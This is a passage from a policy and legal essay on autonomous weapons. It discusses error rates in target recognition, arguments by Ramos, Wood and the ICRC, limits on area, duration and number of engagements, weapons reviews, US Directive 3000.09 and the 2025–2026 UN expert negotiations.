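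This advantage disappears if the weapon makes enough new mistakes. Suppose it also searches for its own targets and picks a civilian object in 8 out of 100 attacks. It would then endanger civilians in roughly 11 out of 100 attacks, slightly more than the shells. A designer can keep the benefit and avoid this added risk by letting the software cancel an attack but not choose a target, as in last-mile guidance with an automatic abort. The case for using sensors to cancel attacks is therefore much stronger than the case for using them to select targets.

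The abort function depends on detecting people, and the search-and-rescue detectors found almost nobody in real photographs taken at night. If a weapon detected no one and treated that as proof that the street was empty, it would continue the attack. A commander who expects the weapon to turn away may also approve attacks that they would not have made with a shell. In the example, if the share of attacks in which civilians enter the area rose from 10% to 40%, the weapon would endanger civilians in 12 of every 100 attacks, even though it aborted 70% of the attacks in which they entered.

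### Ramos on judgement in close combat

Ramos's platoon had been in a firefight in the Afghan mountains for twenty hours when he made a mistake that wounded two of his Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He concedes that a system comparing the reports and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome.

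Ramos objects to letting a machine make the decision itself. To tell whether a person at a window is hanging out washing or preparing to shoot, a soldier considers behaviour, social cues and what has happened on that street. He says that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and other defence figures treat AI's inability to make such judgements as temporary, and expect more data and computing power to fix it. Ramos replies that some problems do not come from a lack of data. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea.

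The earlier example of pickups with weapons hidden under tarpaulins supports part of Ramos's argument, because more pictures would not reveal the cargo. A soldier watching the same video couldn't see the cargo either. The soldier may know more about the surroundings, but a future system could have access to some of that knowledge too. Ramos argues persuasively that close combat requires judgement about intent, but his evidence doesn't show how often soldiers judge it correctly, or that software could never do better.

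His reaction to the mistake suggests another reason for keeping a person in charge. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A machine cannot take responsibility in that way. Someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths would want to see the error rates, but someone who thinks a person must answer for each decision to kill would object to an autonomous weapon even if it had a lower error rate than soldiers.

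### Why nobody can compare the error rates fairly

Armed forces tend to use autonomous weapons for easy tasks, such as missile defence at sea, while soldiers have to fight in harder settings, such as towns. Comparing their overall mistakes could therefore be misleading, even with a record of every attack. In the following invented example, the machines make twice as many mistakes as the people in each setting.

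| Setting | Attacks by people | Wrong attacks | Attacks by machines | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| Town | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 91 (9.1%) | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) |

The machines' overall error rate is less than half that of the people only because the machines did most of their work at sea. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the figures in the bottom row, but a commander who relied on them and used machines instead of people in towns would double the number of mistakes there.

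The records also count different things. A published count of civilian casualties may combine mistakes, deliberate attacks and harm that a commander foresaw and accepted. Investigators examine some strikes closely and never hear of others. In many attacks that use software, both people and software contribute to the decision, so nobody can attribute a mistake to only one of them. In Minab, for example, the error may have come from the database, the analysts, the people who approved the target or some combination.

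Some of the necessary data could come from a controlled trial. Researchers would need recorded scenes from combat, with reliable information about who each person was and what they were doing. They would give the same scenes, with the same time limit, to four groups:

- soldiers working alone;
- soldiers with advice from software;
- software working alone;
- software whose attacks a soldier can veto.

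The researchers would count wrong attacks and missed targets separately for each kind of setting. They would need both counts because a group that never fired would make no wrong attacks, but no army would accept it. They would also include some scenes in which they knew the software was wrong, to measure how often the soldiers overruled it. The software's developers must not have seen any of the scenes before.

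The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 independent decisions from each group. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, they would need about 47,000 from each group, and the same number again for each additional setting they wanted to compare. Soldiers watching recordings in safety would not feel the fear that Arkin worries about, so the trial might overstate how well people perform in battle.

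Combat records could help correct for this if armed forces kept them in the same form for people and machines. Each record would need to include what the operator and the software could see, what each recommended, how long the decision took and who was actually at the target. Armed forces would also need to record attacks that were called off, because when a pilot decides not to strike in order to spare civilians, there is no damage for investigators to find.

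## What the evidence implies for limits on use and for civilian protection

A commander must decide whether to use an autonomous weapon without knowing how often it goes wrong in battle. States that want new rules have the same problem. They can prohibit weapons that are too unpredictable or restrict where and how armed forces use autonomous weapons.

### Whether an unpredictable weapon is indiscriminate

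The case for prohibition starts from the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which covers attacks with any weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC warns that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike. An attacker who cannot foresee a weapon's effects can hardly limit them. For this reason, the ICRC had already asked states in 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

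Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, share the worry but see a difficulty with the ban, because predictability is a matter of degree. Any weapon that adapts to its surroundings is somewhat unpredictable, and no armed force would want one that was completely unpredictable, so a ban needs a dividing line somewhere in between. They would set that line according to the overall risk, meaning how likely harm is, how bad it would be and how good the information behind the estimate is. A very unpredictable weapon might then be acceptable if it could do almost no damage.

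Wood's reply, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, is that the rule of distinction mainly governs attacks and not weapons. A bomb has no ability to tell a soldier from a cleaner, so the person who drops it has to make the distinction. Wood thinks the same applies to an autonomous weapon, and illustrates it with an attack on an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work in the building, and a few dozen more work in an office next door. The target is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can choose between two weapons:

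- A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building and might cause some harm next door.
- A small armed drone would search the building for people in uniform or carrying weapons. It sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians.

Critics would say that the drone violates distinction because it selects the cleaner as a target, whereas the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally. Wood replies that no one would have committed this violation, because a drone carries out a process and cannot break the law, and the commander aimed at the command centre in both cases. Wood concludes that the law would require the commander to use the drone, since attackers must choose the means that minimise civilian harm.

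The example is persuasive, but partly because the commander knows how many mistakes to expect. Even if that number is wrong and the drone shoots everyone it meets, it will kill no more than ten civilians as long as it stays inside the building. That is no worse than the bomb and within the limit of 20, but it depends on the walls rather than the software. If the drone got into the office next door and 36 people were working there, it could kill 46. Wood's argument is therefore much stronger for a confined drone than for one that searches a district, and he accepts that an autonomous weapon without limits of time and place could pose grave risks over a large area.

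The argument also depends on what counts as the target. Wood treats the command centre as the target and the cleaner's death as incidental harm. Sari's view that attackers have to verify the actual person or object attacked suggests that the cleaner is a target, because the drone fires at the cleaner individually. On that reading, an attacker who expects the drone to shoot several cleaners by mistake has not verified the targets, even if the total harm is proportionate. The law was written for weapons that people aim at particular objects, and it is unclear which reading applies when software aims them.

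### How much uncertainty the law allows

The two sides use similar tests but reach different conclusions. The ICRC asks whether people can predict a weapon's effects "sufficiently", and Wood asks whether the weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission". Both tests allow some uncertainty, and neither sets a numerical threshold. They disagree about what should happen when nobody knows whether a weapon passes. The ICRC wants states to rule out such weapons in advance. Wood would leave the decision to the commander, who could lawfully use a less predictable weapon in fewer situations.

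Wood's approach has the advantage of letting a commander use a weapon that would spare civilians in a particular attack. But it relies on the commander's estimate, and commanders have little to base one on. The Air Force's overconfident target recognition program, for instance, would have misled them.

Under the Rendulic rule, the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. Wood uses the rule to explain why an infantryman in a trench would have to spare a wounded soldier whom a pilot strafing the same trench need not recognise as wounded. He says the standard for an autonomous weapon depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

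Applied carelessly, this rule could reward an army for not testing its weapons. An army that never tested its drone in smoke could say it had no information that the drone fails there. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target limits that excuse, but a company commander can't run 3,000 trials in the middle of a battle. The army has to test the drone beforehand, or the commander has to treat the missing information as a reason for caution.

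Wood is more optimistic about machines' ability to recognise people than the experiments justify. He argues that soldiers in wars between states usually wear uniforms, that the law protects only those who clearly express an intention to surrender, and that machines can recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. In a civil war, where fighters may look like civilians, an autonomous weapon could hold fire until someone used a weapon. It would then fail to identify lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone, and Wood says that a cautious program should treat them as civilians until it has conclusive evidence otherwise.

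Holding fire in this way would protect many people, provided the software can tell a rifle from a mop and see who is aiming at whom. The laboratory experiments give little reason to assume it can, especially at night. Wood's case is much stronger for weapons that attack tanks, ships and missiles. He says these weapons make up the vast majority of those in use and under development.

### How operating limits bound the harm

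Users can reduce their dependence on the software by limiting what it can do. The following numbers are invented. If a weapon examines every civilian object in its search area once, then

expected wrongful engagements = civilian objects per square kilometre × area × false positive rate

With 40 civilian objects per square kilometre, an area of 25 square kilometres and a false positive rate of 1%, the weapon would attack ten civilian objects on average if it had enough ammunition. In one square kilometre, it would attack an average of 0.4, or two objects in every five missions. The table also shows what happens if conditions at the front raise the false positive rate fivefold. The last column is for a drone that can attack only once, assuming that its errors are independent and that it finds no real target first.

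| Search area | False positive rate | Expected wrongful engagements without a cap | Chance that a single-attack drone hits a civilian object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km² | 1% | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 25 km² | 5% | 50 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 km² | 1% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 1 km² | 5% | 2 | 87% |

Shrinking the area reduces the expected harm in proportion, whatever the false positive rate. The smaller area at the worse rate produces a fifth as many wrongful engagements as the larger area at the better rate. Before the battle, a commander can measure an area on a map but can't measure the false positive rate.

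A cap on engagements limits how many wrongful attacks a drone can make, even if its classifier fails completely. But it doesn't make each attack any more likely to be right. In the 25-square-kilometre area, a drone limited to one attack would almost certainly attack something civilian if it found no enemy.

The cap is most valuable when the error rate is uncertain. Suppose a commander searching one square kilometre thinks there is an 80% chance that the 1% error rate from testing still holds and a 20% chance that it has risen to 20%. The expected number of wrongful engagements is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 8, or 1.92. A commander who used only the more likely rate would expect 0.4, about a fifth of that number. A cap of one attack reduces the expected number from 1.92 to about 0.46, mostly because it cuts the number expected at the 20% error rate from 8 to about 1.

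This calculation also suggests how to apply the proportionality rule to a weapon whose performance is uncertain. The rule concerns the harm an attacker may expect, and a reasonable expectation should include the chance that the test result does not apply.

Limits on duration matter because civilians move. If 20 more vehicles drive into the square kilometre every hour, a drone that stays for three hours will examine 100 objects instead of 40. At a 1% false positive rate, the expected number of wrongful engagements rises from 0.4 to 1, even if the drone examines each one only once.

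A limit on target types helps if it excludes the objects that the classifier confuses with targets. Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that may attack heavy construction vehicles. Suppose that 36 of the 40 objects in the square kilometre are cars, with a false positive rate of 0.2%, and four are construction machines, with a rate of 8.2%. The average is still 1%, but the four machines account for more than 80% of the expected wrongful engagements. Moving the search area away from the building site would protect civilians better than halving the area at random.

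The ICRC also wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A tank qualifies, but a school occupied by soldiers does not, because it is military only through its use. This restriction would exclude the hardest cases of concept shift, such as a pickup that carried a family last month and carries weapons now. It would also rule out some lawful targets, and the software would still have to recognise tanks and other military objects correctly.

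### What limits cannot prevent

The limits differ in how much they rely on the technology they are supposed to control. A drone with a single warhead can't exceed a cap of one attack, and a timer is simple to build and test. A boundary on a map is less dependable if the drone finds its position by satellite, since jamming can disrupt the signal. A limit on target types works only as well as the classifier that identifies them. An army that is unsure of its software should therefore rely mostly on small payloads and short missions.

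Limiting the number of attacks each drone can make doesn't cap the total when an army can launch many drones. If it launches 50 drones with one warhead each, they can make up to 50 wrongful attacks, and the same flaw may affect them all because they run the same software. Drones that fly without radios can't share a count of the attacks they have made. The only secure way to cap the total is to launch fewer drones.

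Repeated use has the same effect over time. A commander who searches 25 separate areas of one square kilometre, with 40 civilian objects in each, should expect ten wrongful engagements, as many as from one search of the whole area. Small areas help if the commander chooses places with few civilian objects, or examines the results of each mission before ordering the next. In an area with two civilian objects, the expected number per search falls to 0.02.

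The army also has to know roughly where the enemy is. Otherwise, a weapon confined to a small area will usually find nothing, and commanders will be tempted to widen the area. Objectors can fairly say that strict limits make the weapon least useful when soldiers need it most. But an army that can't locate the enemy to within a few kilometres also knows little about the civilians in the area.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that people differ in how easily they can leave an area or survive an attack on the services they use, which a count of engagements leaves out. Destroying a generator may be a minor loss in a warehouse but could kill patients in a hospital, so a limit on the number of attacks is a poor guide to the number of deaths.

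Operating limits would not have prevented the deaths in Zaporizhzhia either. The Russian drone already had a restricted destination and could explode only once, but people had sent it to a petrol station and it crashed on the way. Such limits protect civilians from mistakes in selecting targets, but not from a commander who chooses a civilian target, and only partly from a drone that crashes.

### Legal reviews and the American directive

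Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires many states to review any new weapon they study, develop, buy or adopt, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can approve a weapon with conditions. For the drone in the example, they might permit missions of up to 20 minutes over open country and prohibit use in towns until testers had measured its false positive rate there.

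A peacetime review can't establish whether a future attack will be lawful, because that depends on who is nearby and how important the target is. It can show commanders which estimates they may rely on and which conditions nobody has tested, so it is the best existing answer to the problem of ignorance under the Rendulic rule. But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret.

In September 2026, the UN's group of governmental experts disagreed about when a software update should require a state to repeat the review, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The draft called for a new review when a change had a "substantial" effect on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The United Kingdom preferred "material", the term more familiar to reviewers, while Mexico shared other states' concerns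 about "substantial". With either word, an engineer who has a new version every five days would not know which versions need a review. A state could make the rule usable by requiring a review whenever the old and new versions give different results on more than a set share of recent footage, or whenever the rules for opening fire change.

Ukraine told the meeting that some states that haven't joined the Protocol have effective review procedures, while some that have joined have none. A state's legal duty to conduct reviews is therefore a poor guide to whether it does so.

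The United States has not joined the Protocol but has its own policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which depend on the weapon and the situation. It does not require a person to approve each target. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions and against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its users intend. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions.

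Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from approval, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the approval requirement if the military need is urgent.

These requirements closely match the operating limits in the example, but the directive sets no maximum error rate and no number of trials. Its effect depends largely on how strictly officials apply it, and the Pentagon has cut the office that oversees realistic testing. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, because it is a policy, not a statute.

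### The December draft and the September debate

Most of these ideas appear in *Rolling text* (2025), the UN experts' draft as of 18 December 2025. One paragraph prohibits using autonomous weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate" or otherwise incapable of lawful use. The next prohibits using them when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires, "in the circumstances of their use".

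The last phrase combines the ICRC's point that unforeseeable effects can make an attack unlawful with Wood's point, from the other side of the legal dispute, that this depends on the particular use. A radar-hunting weapon might be lawful over open sea but prohibited over a city with civilian transmitters. The paragraph doesn't specify how accurately the user must anticipate the effects.

The draft also told states how they should keep control of these weapons:

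- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the mission.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

At the experts' final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the draft's measures on human control of mission parameters and on deactivation. A drone without a radio could meet the deactivation requirement with a self-destruct timer, since the draft accepts self-destruction as an alternative. The timer would limit how long the drone could search, but nobody could use it to call off an attack if children appeared.

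By early September, the draft also contained a paragraph that required autonomous weapons to be predictable and reliable and mentioned explainability and traceability. Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama supported it. So did Ukraine, which is fighting a war with increasingly autonomous drones. Its delegate called the requirement "ordinary common sense", because any responsible commander wants a weapon that is reliable and predictable.

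France proposed putting "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the terms, and Australia, Singapore and Japan supported this. The United Kingdom also wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable". Australia said that the terms have separate technical meanings, and that what matters is whether a weapon is predictable enough to inform human judgement and comply with the law. Singapore noted that states were still asking what standard the paragraph set.

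The qualifier "sufficiently" is reasonable, because no weapon is perfectly predictable and a requirement without it would either prohibit everything or mean very little. But it also lets each state judge its own weapons by a standard it does not have to disclose. States could make the standard stricter by requiring a written estimate of the expected number of wrongful engagements before each type of use, with the conditions it assumes and the evidence for it. Commanders and investigators could then compare the estimate with what happened.

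Some states went further and argued that these concepts do not correspond to existing legal duties. A delegation from Utrecht University replied that the law implicitly requires predictability, because attackers can't take precautions or judge proportionality unless they can foresee the effects of an attack. The delegation nevertheless suggested spreading the substance of the four terms through the text instead of listing them in one paragraph. It pointed out that the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate already requires predictability without using the word, and proposed that states keep operational logs so that investigators could reconstruct what a weapon did.

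The dispute over the wording on testing mattered just as much for civilians. Australia and Mexico wanted simulations to be "realistic". Utrecht's delegation objected to deleting "variable" before "environments", because a state could then test a weapon in a narrow range of places that did not reflect its actual use. Models trained to find people in Afghanistan did much worse in the Philippines, so testing in only one country would have missed the problem. The United Kingdom thought simulations were unnecessary if a state could establish a weapon's performance in other ways.

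### What states adopted

The chair removed a paragraph against making, buying or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully from the revised draft he circulated the day before the deadline. According to a second United Nations transcript, Cuba, New Zealand and Chile objected or expressed regret. The draft kept the requirements for predictability, reliability and traceability, but Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same status. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle to accept a weaker one.

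The text became weaker the next day. The final version omits predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations and references to design and development, Human Rights Watch reports. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The adopted document was not immediately public, according to the Swiss news site Watson in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026).

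The deletions may matter less than they appear to. On the last afternoon, the draft still contained the paragraph that Utrecht's delegation had identified as the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. When the chair presented the adopted report the following week, he told states that its measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). A state that took this requirement seriously would have to establish how predictable its weapons are, whatever term the text uses.

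Traceability is harder to replace. The United Kingdom described it as the ability to reconstruct where a system's data came from and how the system reached an output. Without such records, an army may never learn that its error rate has risen. Utrecht's proposal for logs was modest, but it would probably have helped civilians more than the word "predictable".

States also disagree about what they accepted. Before the adoption, Türkiye told the meeting that the elements created no new legal obligations, and that "must" in the text only reflected duties a state already had. Türkiye is not party to Additional Protocol I, so it would conduct legal reviews only according to its own obligations. According to a United Nations transcript, it also said that the report should not become the basis for a binding treaty or require anyone to share source code or training data.

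At the same meeting, the chair explained that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A system that could select its own targets would therefore count even if its owner usually let a pilot choose them. This prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the rules by advertising a drone as remotely piloted. But the definition also covers older defensive weapons with good records, which makes a ban on the whole category less practical and strengthens the case for rules that depend on how a weapon is used.

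### Two more years of talks

In November 2026, the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide what to do with the report. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument, and 70 of them were parties to the Convention, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations.

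The Convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The experts have two years and may recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument remained possible. Campaigners called the decision a delay, and the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

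Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. Russia had argued against them in September, saying that the law of war already applies in full, that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, and that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WFTV, says that both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons.

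Russia is right that existing law applies, and Wood's example shows how an autonomous weapon could reduce harm in a particular attack. A badly written ban might force a commander to use the bomb instead of the confined drone. But these are not arguments against the more modest rules in the December draft. Limits on area, duration and engagements would leave the drone available, and a duty to test and keep records would produce the kind of evidence missing from Russia's statement, which gave no figures.

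The stronger objection to such rules is that an enemy may ignore them. A state that limits its drones to one square kilometre and 20 minutes gives up some military advantage, and it can't easily check whether a rival's software contains the same limits. A software update can also remove them overnight. Inspectors could count warheads or measure fuel tanks more easily than inspect code, which is another reason to prefer physical limits.

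States could instead negotiate outside the Convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. They negotiated the treaty on anti-personnel mines this way in the 1990s, and neither country joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it, which might not include the largest developers.
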